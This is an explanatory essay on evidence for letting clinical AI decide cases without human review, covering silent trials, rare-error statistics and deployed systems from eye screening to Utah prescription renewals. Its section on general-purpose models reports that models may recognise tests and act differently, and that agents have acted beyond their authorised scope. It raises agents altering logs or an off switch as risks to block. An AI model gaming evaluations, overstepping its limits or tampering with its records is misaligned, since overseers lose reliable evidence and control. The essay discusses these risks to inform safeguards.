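In the German PRAIM study, radiologists found 20 cancers in women whose mammograms the AI had tagged "normal", even though they could see the tag. Without their review, screening would have missed all 20. Some people would accept that if it meant radiologists no longer had to read roughly 155,000 mammograms, but they could not judge the trade-off without knowing how many cancers would be missed.

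*GUIDE* (2026), which describes a system for updating clinical guidelines, tested the system without its human expert, AI assistant and second AI reviewer. The single AI agent left at each step did much worse, letting in many irrelevant articles and failing to notice missing information, such as how a trial had randomised its patients. Because the test removed all three at once, it doesn't show how much of the decline came from losing the expert.

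Advisory trials can also make an AI look worse than it is, because people often reject its good advice. In either case, someone has to measure the AI by itself. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) proposes requiring more evidence the more autonomous the AI is and the more it could affect patients. In January 2026 it described autonomous use as "not currently permissible or well-evidenced".

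Before an AI's output takes effect without review, an organisation should be able to show:

1. which cases the AI will decide, with limits that staff or software can check;
2. how the AI alone compares with current practice on those cases;
3. how often it makes severe errors, counted separately from minor ones;
4. that reviewing these cases prevents too little harm to justify the cost;
5. that the system detects cases outside its limits;
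6. that there is a safe fallback when the AI can't decide;
7. who answers for harm;
8. what will bring human review back.

### Limits that someone can check

A limit on what an AI may decide without review should be specific enough for software to enforce, such as "CT head scans of adults from these two scanners" rather than "routine head scans". The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices* (2026) gives a hypothetical case in which a hospital uses an AI to move urgent head scans up the reading list. The AI is not approved for children, but children's scans go to the same list. A radiographer sees signs of bleeding in a child's brain but says nothing, assuming that the AI will flag it, and the scan waits for hours.

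If an AI follows readable rules, experts can check its limits rule by rule. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies this approach to decisions about kidneys from deceased donors. Clinicians would have to audit 113 rules instead of 21,574 organs. For each rule, they would let the AI apply it, send the cases it covers back to people, or consider the opposite action if policy or research had changed. In a demonstration, a language model acting as the auditor kept 62 rules, sent the cases covered by 43 back to people, and marked eight for reconsideration. Clinicians would still have to do the real audit. They can't just check the rules against past decisions, because those decisions may have been wrong.

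### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the AI analyses new cases as they arrive, but the people making the decisions can't see its output. This tests how well the AI performs on its own on real cases, without putting anyone at risk.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) shows why it is worth testing an AI on new patients without letting its predictions affect their care. The AI used ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney would need surgery. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a random kidney that needs surgery above a random one that does not, was 0.90 on images held back from the original 294 patients. In a silent trial with 150 new patients, the AUC was 0.50, no better than chance, and the AI flagged every kidney at the chosen cut-off.

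The new patients were younger, and the obstruction was more often on the right side, but allowing for these differences barely helped. The main cause was that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. When the researchers saved the new images as JPEGs, the same model's AUC rose to 0.84. After retraining, the model reached an AUC of 0.92 in a second silent trial, where it caught 99% of the kidneys that needed surgery and correctly cleared 52% of the others. A doctor would soon have noticed an AI that flagged everyone, but an automated referral system would have referred every infant.

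A silent trial can't show what would happen if the AI's answers affected care, because during the trial they don't. Kwong and colleagues counted a kidney as obstructed if the patient eventually had surgery for it. If surgeons operate too readily, a trial scored this way will count the AI as wrong when it correctly advises against an operation they went on to perform. *AI as an intervention* therefore treats silent trials as a step towards trials that measure what happens to patients, ideally with random assignment. For automated use, that means a trial in which the AI's decisions take effect in one group.

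Hospitals already use silent trials as safety evidence. An NHS evaluation, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*, included its silent-trial results in the safety documents for the live system. However, the review *Clinical AI Beyond Development* reports no formal guidance on how to run a silent trial and wide variation in practice. A claim that an AI has passed a silent trial means little unless the hospital set the cut-off, the number of cases and the standard for passing before the trial began.

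### Choosing a margin when the harm is death

In MASAI, the non-inferiority margin was 20% more interval cancers. *The Non-Inferiority Margin*, a tutorial on drug trials, calls such a margin "a clinical and ethical judgment" and describes two steps for choosing it. The first is to establish how much better the existing treatment is than no treatment, since a new treatment that loses all of that benefit is useless. The second is to decide how much of the benefit it is acceptable for patients to lose.

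This can give an indefensible answer when the harm is death. Suppose 400 of every 100,000 patients die without care and 100 die under current practice, so current practice saves 300. A trial that allowed the AI to lose half of this benefit would allow up to 150 more deaths per 100,000 patients. Nobody should agree to that to save doctors' time. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) guidance on non-inferiority trials explicitly makes no recommendations about using them to evaluate a drug's safety.

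It would be better to base the margin on what patients get in return. If automation frees 5,000 hours of doctors' time per 100,000 cases, and doctors prevent one death for every 1,000 hours they spend on other patients, it could prevent five deaths elsewhere. The margin should then be below five extra deaths per 100,000 cases, and only if the hospital commits to spending those hours on other patients. If the only gain is money, the margin puts a price on lives, and a public body should set it openly before the trial. The people who benefit may also not be those who bear the extra risk.

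The stricter the margin, the larger the trial. For an event rate $p$ that is the same in both groups and a margin $M$, the number of patients per group is roughly

$$n=\frac{15.7\,p(1-p)}{M^2}$$

A trial needs about 390,000 patients per group to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 20% increase in deaths, or 20 more per 100,000 here, at the usual standard of proof. Ruling out an increase of five per 100,000 takes 6.3 million patients per group.

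Few organisations could run the second trial. A silent trial needs far fewer cases because the AI and the doctors judge the same patients, so researchers only have to investigate the cases where they disagree and a sample of those where they agree. But researchers can only count errors that could have led to a death, and someone has to estimate how many would have. Organisations could instead automate only cases in which even a wrong answer is unlikely to kill the patient.

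Trials should also compare every new version with the original practice, because small losses add up. If each version may have a death rate 20% higher than the one before, four successive versions could double the death rate without any of them failing its trial.

### The arithmetic of rare harms

If doctors make 500 errors per 100,000 cases, 5 of them fatal, and an AI makes 400, 12 of them fatal, the AI is more accurate but causes more than twice as many deaths. The organisation therefore has to count fatal errors separately, and because they are rare, it needs a great many cases.

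If the true rate of a severe error is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives an upper limit, at 95% confidence, of about

$$p=\frac{3}{n}$$

To show that the rate of severe errors is below 1 in 100,000, the organisation needs about 300,000 cases without one. If its plan allows for one severe error, it needs about 474,000 cases.

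| Severe errors allowed | Cases needed to show a rate below 1 in 100,000 | Chance that a system with a true rate of 1 in 500,000 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300,000 | 55% |
| 1 | 474,000 | 75% |
| 2 | 630,000 | 87% |

The last column shows that a system five times as safe as required would still fail the shortest test almost half the time. The organisation must also choose the row in advance. If it plans for 300,000 clean cases but would extend the test to 474,000 after one error, a system right at the limit has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

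*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock from the research organisation RAND, applied the same formula to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars do no worse, they would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Measuring the same death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

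A contributor to an engineers' mailing list replied, in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that 100,000 cars driven for an hour a day could cover the 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. They would cover the first 275 million in about five months. But a fleet of that size shares the road with the public, so it is no longer a test before release. If the cars were three times as deadly as human drivers, about nine people would die over those 275 million miles.

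### What weakens the count

The formula treats every case as an independent trial, but many AI failures have a shared cause. The Royal College of Radiologists describes a breast-screening site where a routine software upgrade to the mammography machine tripled the AI's recall rate, to nearly 50% of women. If a hospital had 300,000 cases without a failure, over a period that included ten upgrades, it would have strong evidence about ordinary days but much weaker evidence about the next upgrade. Ten harmless upgrades only show that the chance of a harmful one is below about 26%.

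A count of errors is also weaker evidence when some outcomes are unknown. If only a quarter of severe errors come to light, 300,000 cases with no known error support an upper limit on the severe error rate of 1 in 25,000, not 1 in 100,000. In parole decisions, mistaken refusals never come to light.

Model updates can reset the count of cases to zero. A service that handles 60,000 cases a year and gets a new version every three months has only 15,000 cases per version. Even with no errors in those cases, it can show only that the error rate is below 1 in 5,000. Refusing all updates doesn't solve the problem, because it also blocks corrections and leaves the AI out of date as patients and equipment change.

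Some of the evidence about the old version can still be used after an update. The hospital can run the old and new versions on the same 300,000 stored cases. If their answers differ in 200, experts can study those 200, and the old record still applies to the rest. This works only for the kinds of cases that have been stored. The hospital also has to know about the update, and the Royal College of Radiologists reports that its members worry about changes that vendors don't announce. The college wants the British regulator to review an AI tool whenever its model changes significantly.

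*When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) examines the newer problem of using a language model to judge whether an update to a clinical AI model is an improvement. FDA guidance lets manufacturers plan changes in advance and calls for justified reference standards and separate test data, but it sets no thresholds for validating a language model as a judge. In a review of 49 healthcare studies that used language models as judges, 13 had no validation by human experts, and the others used a median of three experts. A judge that shares the blind spots of the model it evaluates could approve an update that makes that model more dangerous. The judge can suggest which changes are worth testing, but evidence that a change is safe should come from patients' results.

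### Whether review still adds anything

Human review may add little to an AI's decisions either because the AI makes almost no severe errors or because reviewers miss the ones it makes. Only the first is a reason to drop review. If reviewers are missing severe errors, the organisation should first find out whether more time or better information would help them.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) proposes several ways to test whether reviewers catch an AI's errors. An organisation can plant known errors in the cases under review. It can also compare how often reviewers override the AI with how often the AI is wrong. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases and reviewers override it in 0.1%, they are correcting at most one error in 20. The paper also recommends that reviewers regularly do the task unaided, and that managers compare the time a review takes with the time staff have for it.

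Once the organisation knows what review catches, it can work out how many hours of review it takes to prevent one severe error. If reviewing 100,000 cases takes 5,000 hours and prevents 30 severe errors, that is about 170 hours per error, which is easily justified if the error would have killed someone. If it prevents only one severe error, those 5,000 hours would probably do more good elsewhere. The calculation should also subtract the harm reviewers do when they overturn correct outputs.

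### Unfamiliar cases, fallback and responsibility

A limit protects patients only if something enforces it. Some checks are easy, such as reading a patient's age or the scanner's software version from the file. Others need a detector that estimates whether a case resembles those in the test, and this detector also makes errors. If 1% of cases lie outside the limits and the detector catches 90% of them, one case in 1,000 still reaches an AI that nobody has tested on such cases. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends deliberately testing an AI on difficult images, such as those with metal implant distortion or unusual anatomy, before it moves beyond silent use.

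*Concordance Plausibility Check for Intervention-Conditioned Human Digital Twins* (2026) sets standards for checking computer simulations of patients. It calls for a person to review any case where the evidence is insufficient or conflicting. If the reviewer can't resolve the case, the result is "indeterminate", which is safe when checking a simulation but doesn't settle how to treat a patient with a suspected stroke.

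The fallback is usually a person, so there have to be enough people to take over. If an AI decides 60% of a clinic's cases and the clinic has cut its staff to match, the remaining staff will have two and a half times their normal work when the AI fails. They may also be out of practice. The clinic in the children's scan example used a simpler fallback, moving every child's head scan to the top of the list, whatever it showed.

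Someone must also be accountable for any harm, and it can't sensibly be a doctor who never saw the case. The Royal College of Radiologists lists several proposals, including joint liability for the manufacturer and the hospital, and sole liability for the manufacturer when the AI acts autonomously. It says there is little case law and calls for a national deliberation. Sole liability gives the manufacturer a strong reason to prevent errors, but a weaker one when the hospital causes them, for example by sending children's scans to an AI for adults. Whoever is liable needs access to the records and the power to stop the system.

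The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, a British government commission, published *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* in September 2026. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission wants contracts to state what the manufacturer and the healthcare provider each commit to, and it wants patients to have access to redress. The government has promised a separate response.

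### When to bring review back

The Royal College of Radiologists gives an example, with illustrative numbers, of a trigger for investigation. If the AI and the radiologists disagree about a collapsed lung in 8% of cases instead of 3% over two audits, the hospital looks into those cases and monitors the AI more closely. Under automated use, there is no radiologist's opinion to compare with the AI's, so the hospital loses this warning unless people continue to read a random sample of cases.

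A yearly sample of 3,000 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one severe error if such errors have risen to 1 in 1,000 cases, but only a 26% chance if they have risen to 1 in 10,000. Tracking the share of cases the AI flags would have revealed the effect of the mammography upgrade within days.

Each trigger needs a numerical threshold, a named person who will act on it and a deadline. Otherwise, staff who depend on the AI will find reasons to keep it running. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found little direct evidence of how organisations monitor or retire their models.

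### General-purpose models and agents

General-purpose language models can sometimes tell a test from real use, which an AI that only reads mammograms can't do. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises research in which leading models, when asked, distinguished records of tests from records of real use well above chance. How this awareness affects behaviour is less settled. In one experiment, researchers changed models' awareness of being tested, and their safety-related behaviour shifted, but the size and direction of the shift differed between models. Another group added or removed statements about being tested in the reasoning of openly available models and found at most small effects on their answers.

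Estimates of rare harms assume that a model's error rate is the same in the test and in use, so they are unreliable if the model even occasionally behaves differently when it recognises a test. For example, a model might do something harmful in 1 of 1,000 real cases but only 1 of 100,000 cases it recognises as a test. If it recognises 90% of the test cases, the test will show a rate of about 1 in 9,200. A larger test would estimate that rate more precisely but would not bring it closer to the real one. Checking whether the model mentions the test is not enough, since it may recognise a test without saying so.

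A silent trial on real cases reduces the problem, because nothing in the case itself marks it as a test. Silent trials are much less useful for agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in several steps, such as reading a message, changing a record and ordering a drug. The order never goes out, so the trial can't test how the agent handles the pharmacist's reply. Researchers can simulate the reply, but the agent may then detect the simulation.

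In 2026, AI agents acted outside their authorised scope. A test that scores finished tasks may miss such actions, because its designers looked only for the mistakes they had thought of. The limits on an agent must therefore cover what it can do as well as which cases it handles. An agent that is blocked from ordering drugs can't order the wrong one as long as the block works, and the organisation can test the block separately. The agent should also be unable to alter its records or interfere with its off switch, because a log that the agent could have altered is poor evidence of what it did.

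The harm from one mistake has no natural limit when an AI agent can act again before anyone notices. One interviewee in *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (2026) feared that even unsupervised AI note-taking would severely affect lives once it was used for enough patients.

pslhub's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review* reports that the British commission proposed treating agents like junior doctors, who must show ability over time before they take on more complex work. This is sensible as a limit on how fast an agent gains responsibility. The comparison is weaker as evidence, because a doctor who prescribes safely for a year has usually acquired judgement that carries over to harder cases, and nobody has shown that this is true of an agent. An agent may also receive an update halfway through the year.

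### The cost of waiting

Gathering all this evidence takes time, and meanwhile the errors of current practice harm people. Kalra and Paddock point out that about 32,000 people a year were dying on American roads and that human error caused more than 90% of crashes. If self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, a rule that demands proof before release leads to more deaths each year it keeps them off the road.

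Suppose a service handles a million cases a year, and current practice leads to 100 deaths among them. The best estimate is that using AI would lead to 60. Waiting another year for better evidence would mean 40 more deaths if that estimate is right, but would prevent 40 if the AI would in fact lead to 140. Someone who thinks the estimate is much more likely to be right than the higher figure has a good argument for going ahead.

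But an organisation can usually let an AI decide some cases before it decides them all. The service could let the AI decide a random tenth of the cases for a year and stop if deaths among them reach ten. If the AI is the dangerous one, about four extra deaths would be expected, and there is an 89% chance that the rule would stop it within the year. If it is the safe one, there is an 8% chance that the rule would stop it by mistake, and it would save four people in the first year instead of 40. Kalra and Paddock similarly call for rules that can change as evidence accumulates, and HTN reports that the British commission wants staged authorisation. Both depend on being able to return decisions to people, which is harder once an organisation has dismissed those who used to make them.

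The case for waiting is also stronger when the AI can already help as an adviser. If doctors using the AI would reduce deaths to 65, the year's delay would lead to five additional deaths rather than 40. A delay is justified only if someone uses it to gather the missing evidence.

A patient who can't reach a doctor does not have that alternative. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), which discusses autonomous diagnosis in sub-Saharan Africa, nevertheless argues that no AI should produce a final result that nobody can review. It says every patient or clinician should be able to demand a human review before treatment, and that this should not be a luxury for rich health systems. The right to request a review protects patients from AI errors that nobody would otherwise correct. But if treatment had to wait for a review, a child with signs of severe malaria whose nearest doctor is a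 day's journey away could die first. For that child, the AI's error rate should be compared with the risk of going untreated, not with the error rate of a doctor the child can't reach in time.

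## Automated use in practice

Regulators have allowed several AI systems to decide cases without a person reviewing each one. None of the medical systems described here was tested on enough cases to show that severe errors were rarer than 1 in 100,000. Regulators relied instead on protections such as repeat tests, narrow limits on use and human review that shrinks in stages.

### IDx-DR and diabetic eye disease

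Diabetes can damage the retina long before a patient notices any loss of sight, so patients need regular checks. IDx-DR analyses photographs of the retina that staff take in a primary care clinic, so no clinician has to interpret them. According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), it recommends either referring the patient to an eye specialist or testing again in 12 months.

The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018, the first autonomous diagnostic AI it had authorised in any field of medicine. In its *De Novo Summary (DEN180001)*, the FDA assigned the software a "major level of concern", the category for software whose failure could cause death or serious injury.

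The evidence came from a trial of about 900 adults with diabetes at 10 primary care sites. In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff and Lavin report a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7% for detecting more than mild disease. The targets, fixed in advance, were 85% and 82.5%. The 95% interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true sensitivity could be slightly below the target.

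Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have more than mild disease. At these rates, IDx-DR refers 87 of the 100 and recommends retesting the other 13 in a year. It also refers about 84 of the other 900 patients, so roughly half of all referrals are false alarms. The next test may catch the disease in the 13 missed patients, which makes the errors easier to accept because the disease usually progresses slowly. But it may well miss some of the same patients again if something about their eyes makes the disease hard for the AI to detect.

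Many of these patients would otherwise have no eye test. In the ACCESS trial (Wolf et al., 2024), researchers randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an autonomous AI eye test at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye specialist. Everyone in the AI group completed an eye examination within six months, compared with 22% of those referred to a specialist. The researchers measured completed examinations and follow-up visits, but not whether the AI test prevented vision loss.

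American liability law is mostly a matter for the states and their courts, so authorisation does not settle who is liable for a missed case. The maker of IDx-DR has accepted liability for the system's diagnostic errors and carries malpractice insurance. The American Medical Association adopted a similar principle in 2019, arguing that the developer of an autonomous system is best placed to manage the risk of a misdiagnosis. The clinic remains responsible for taking usable photographs and for acting on a referral.

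The FDA's decision also created a new class of device, which made it easier for competitors to follow. Innolitics, which publishes FDA records, lists a second maker's system, AEYE-DS, as cleared in November 2022 after a trial with 531 subjects. The system's sensitivity was 93.0% and its specificity was 91.4%.

### Normal chest X-rays in Europe

ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, reports chest X-rays on its own when it classifies them as normal with high confidence, and leaves the rest to radiologists. It received European certification in March 2022.

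AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, describes a test of an AI on the X-rays of 1,529 patients from hospitals in the Copenhagen region. Two chest radiologists, with a third to settle disagreements, judged the images without seeing the AI's results. Plesner and colleagues, who published the study in *Radiology* in 2023, found that the AI cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays. It wrongly cleared 10 of the 1,100 abnormal ones, including one of the 617 with a critical finding.

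The 10 errors amount to 0.9% of the abnormal X-rays but about 8% of the 130 that the AI cleared. That share is high largely because 72% of the patients had something abnormal. In primary care, where most X-rays are normal, it should be much lower. In a press release, the manufacturer Oxipit (2022) reported a sensitivity of 99.8%, a specificity of 36.4% and no missed critical findings on 10,000 primary care X-rays from Oulu in Finland.

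The AI saves only a modest amount of work where patients are sicker. In Copenhagen, it correctly cleared only 8% of all X-rays, while Oxipit says ChestLink may automate 15% to 40% of daily reporting. Before a hospital starts using ChestLink, the company estimates that share by analysing the hospital's old X-rays and reports. This is a sensible precaution against a poor fit with the hospital's patients, but it can't reveal problems that begin later, such as those caused by a change of equipment.

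Adoption has been gradual. In June 2025, more than three years after ChestLink was certified, Oxipit (2025) announced that Norway's first pilot of AI for chest X-rays would evaluate it. These studies tested ChestLink on X-rays that clinicians also read, so they don't show what happens to patients when no clinician reads the X-rays.

### Skin lesions in the UK

British patients with a suspicious mole or other skin lesion can have it photographed and assessed remotely. DERM, an AI made by Skin Analytics, assesses these photographs. If it classifies a lesion as harmless, it can take the patient off the urgent cancer pathway without a dermatologist looking at the image.

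Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) conditionally recommended DERM in May 2025. Its *Artificial intelligence (AI) technologies for assessing and triaging skin lesions* (2025) allows NHS services to use DERM for adults on the urgent pathway while researchers gather more evidence, a period that NHS England's *AI based skin lesion analysis technology* puts at three years. Daly, the founder of the company that makes DERM, notes in *NICE recommends DERM for early use within the NHS* that people with brown or black skin (Fitzpatrick types V and VI) should still have a dermatologist's review. Staff can check whether this limit on automation is being followed.

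The most widely quoted result favours the AI. *NHS report touts effectiveness of Skin Analytics' DERM AI melanoma tool* (Philpott, 2024) describes a report on more than 33,500 NHS patients, in which DERM had a negative predictive value of 99.8%, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists who saw patients in person. Negative predictive value is the share of cleared patients who do not have the disease, so the AI missed about 2 cancers per 1,000 patients it cleared, while dermatologists missed about 11 per 1,000.

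This does not prove that the AI is better, because a cautious system can get a high value by clearing only easy cases. Suppose 1,000 patients include 60 with cancer. One system clears 500 patients and misses one cancer, so 99.8% of the patients it clears are cancer-free. Another clears 900 and misses 10, which gives 98.9%. The second misses nine more cancers but spares 400 more people an urgent appointment. Choosing between them requires knowing how many patients each system clears and how serious each type of error is, as well as the two percentages.

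NICE is also unsure about the practical benefit. Its *Resource impact summary report* says that automated DERM could redirect more harmless lesions than remote assessment by dermatologists alone, but that better evidence is needed on how this affects clinics' capacity. NICE reviewed the guidance in March 2026 and left its recommendations unchanged.

### Prescription renewals in Utah

In October 2025, Utah agreed to let Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions that a licensed clinician had already written. The state's office for AI policy can temporarily suspend specific rules for a company while it studies the results. The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the procedure. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The AI checks a national prescription database, asks about side effects, other drugs and recent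 illness, then renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It can't change a dose or renew a controlled drug.

Utah has since approved similar pilots, each of which reduces physician review in stages.

| Pilot | Reviewed before the prescription goes out | Reviewed afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic, original terms | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients | 5–10% each month |
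| Legion Health, psychiatric drug renewals | First 250 requests, over 98% agreement required | Next 1,000, over 99% agreement required | Monthly random sample |
| Nolla Health, new acne prescriptions | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients, weekly | At least 10% each month |

Even if physicians reviewed 1,250 renewals in the first two stages and found none seriously harmful, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as 1 in 400. At 10,000 renewals a year, that would be about 25 seriously harmful renewals.

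The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after it was made, and urged the state to suspend the pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused, pointing out that a physician still reviewed every refill. That was a good answer to concerns about immediate danger, but it did not address whether the later stages would be safe.

About three months into the pilot, the state reported no serious safety incidents. In *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, it also reported that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet and that outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users tried to trick the system.

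Results for the first five months came out in May. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. TechTarget reports that physicians considered 31% of the AI's referrals to them overcautious. At these rates, 1,000 requests would include about 65 renewals that a physician disputed and 87 referrals that a physician thought unnecessary.

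An agreement rate of 91% would fail the 98% test that the state set for Legion. Doctronic's original terms listed agreement with physicians as a benchmark but set no pass mark. The disagreements may matter less than their number suggests, because Doctronic rated those in its early reports as minor-to-moderate risk at most. But Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that the sample was small and the reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has started an independent review. All these results also come from the stage when a physician checked every renewal.

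The state later tightened the terms. Under the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs 250 filled prescriptions before it can move to the second stage, instead of 250 across all drugs, and the office must approve the move. If the groups match the nine or so drug classes on Doctronic's list, physicians will check more than 2,000 prescriptions in the first stage. This is a clear improvement, because a record with allergy tablets is weak evidence of performance with blood thinners. The office also removed butalbital, a sedative, and flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats. The pilot's first term ran to October 2026, and any extension needed a new decision.

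By then, Utah had gone further by letting Nolla's AI issue first prescriptions for acne, which it has done since 5 October, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026). The pilot covers eight creams and gels, and their most likely side effects are redness and dryness. Nolla met with the licensing board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

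### Ground-collision avoidance

Some automatic systems take control only when a person is about to make a fatal mistake. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) in American F-16 fighters compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. If it predicts an imminent crash, it rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, the system acts at the last instant and needs no action from the pilot, who can override it.

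Having the system take over late solves much of the problem of who should decide. Fighter pilots often fly low on purpose, so a system that intervened early would overrule many good decisions. A pilot still heading for the ground at the last instant has probably lost track of the danger or passed out. Requiring the pilot's approval would fail in those cases, whereas a right to override still lets an alert pilot stop the manoeuvre.

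Engineers could also test the rare event itself, because pilots can repeatedly fly towards a mountain. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that one series of flight tests included about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 flight hours. A hospital can't test a cancer-detecting AI this way, because it can't create cancers for the AI to find.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes the case of one of these pilots, a trainee who lost consciousness under high acceleration. The laboratory also claims that the system can prevent 98% of fatal F-16 crashes in which a working aircraft hits the ground. Confirming that figure would require a count of the crashes the system failed to prevent, as well as those it prevented.

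### Michigan's fraud software

Michigan's unemployment agency automated its fraud decisions and later had to put people back in charge of them. From October 2013, its MiDAS software compared claimants' records with employers' and could issue a fraud finding without staff reviewing the case. The software followed fixed rules and did not learn from data. Claimants found guilty had to repay the benefits and could owe a penalty of four times that amount.

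Many claimants learned they had been accused of fraud only when the state took their wages or tax refunds, because the software had sent its questions to online accounts they no longer used. It treated a missing reply as evidence against them. Appeals and a federal lawsuit filed in 2015 exposed the problem, and that year the agency stopped making fraud findings by software alone.

The agency then reviewed its old cases, and Charette reports the results in IEEE Spectrum's *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018). The software had decided 40,195 cases alone, and 85% of its fraud findings were wrong. Another 22,589 cases had some human involvement, and 44% of the fraud findings in those cases were wrong. The error rate may have been lower because people prevented errors or because staff handled clearer cases, but human involvement did not make the process reliable.

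The agency could have found this out within weeks by fully investigating a random sample. With an error rate of 85%, 20 cases would almost certainly have been enough. It had no such sample, so discovery depended on people with the money and knowledge to challenge the agency.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Every Utah renewal carries a physician's name, even if no physician has seen the case. The state has agreed not to discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber, but patients keep their right to sue. Other people are responsible for monitoring the system or taking over when it fails.

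The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why supervising an automated system is harder than it looks. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave the operator whatever they can't work out how to automate. The operator must watch a system that rarely fails, but people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens. The operator must also take over when something unusual goes wrong, which requires more skill than routine work, despite having had little practice for months.

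Bainbridge added that the first generation of supervisors relies on skills they learned by doing the job themselves, which their successors may never acquire. Her last irony is that the most reliable systems may need the largest investment in training, since their operators get the least practice.

She was writing about industrial plants and aircraft. In AI, her argument applies strongly to a radiologist who must catch an AI's occasional errors in a long list of normal images, but only weakly to IDx-DR, where nobody has to take over in the middle of a test and a clinic can send the patient to a specialist.

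### The Polish colonoscopy study

The best-known evidence of lost skill among doctors is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025), a study of four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. The AI marks possible adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, during a colonoscopy. After that change, doctors did some colonoscopies with AI and others without it.

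The researchers compared only colonoscopies done without AI, in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. The number of colonoscopies in the data, including those done with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and busier doctors may have searched less carefully. The patients may also have differed in ways that adjusting for age and sex did not capture. Detection with AI was 25.3%, also below the earlier rate without it. Since these tools usually raise detection, this suggests that workload or patients had changed, although a loss of skill could have lowered detection both with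 and without AI.

Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill they have practised for years. A change in attention seems more plausible, if doctors had come to expect the software to point things out, and it might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. A trial that introduced AI at randomly chosen centres, while others continued without it, could separate the effect of AI from other changes over time.

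### Keeping reviewers able to review

The most obvious remedy is regular work without AI, and evidence from aviation supports part of the case for it. Casner, Geven and colleagues (*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, but they had more trouble keeping track of their position and diagnosing failures without automation. Practice should therefore include making the judgement, and a doctor who only confirms an AI's marks gets little practice at that.

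In the Polish study, doctors still did 47% of colonoscopies without AI, and detection in those procedures fell anyway. If AI caused the fall, even frequent unaided work did not prevent it. Patients can also miss out on a benefit when doctors work unaided, if the AI would have helped. Radiologists can reduce that risk by reading an image unaided and then checking the AI's answer, but this takes extra time.

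Seeded test cases, which have known answers and look like ordinary work, have stronger experimental support. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a clinic's normal workload over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers, compared with 12% when they read the same images in a session where half had cancer. People miss more when there is rarely anything to find, as when they review the output of an AI that is usually right.

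Wolfe and colleagues (2007) asked volunteers to search simulated luggage X-rays for weapons. When weapons were rare, volunteers missed fewer of them if they had first done short bursts of searching with many weapons and immediate feedback. Airports use a related method, in which software inserts images of fictional weapons into real X-rays. The volunteers were not experts, so a hospital that tries this approach should measure whether the benefit lasts in its own staff. It also has to make sure that no result from a fictional test case enters a real patient's record.

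Fully reviewing a random sample of cases helps reviewers stay competent only if someone tells them the right answers. Small samples can also miss rare errors. If Doctronic's AI handled 1,000 renewals a month and physicians checked 5%, they would see 600 a year. An error that affected 1 renewal in 1,000 would have only a 45% chance of appearing in that year's sample. The physicians should also judge the sampled cases before they see the AI's decision.

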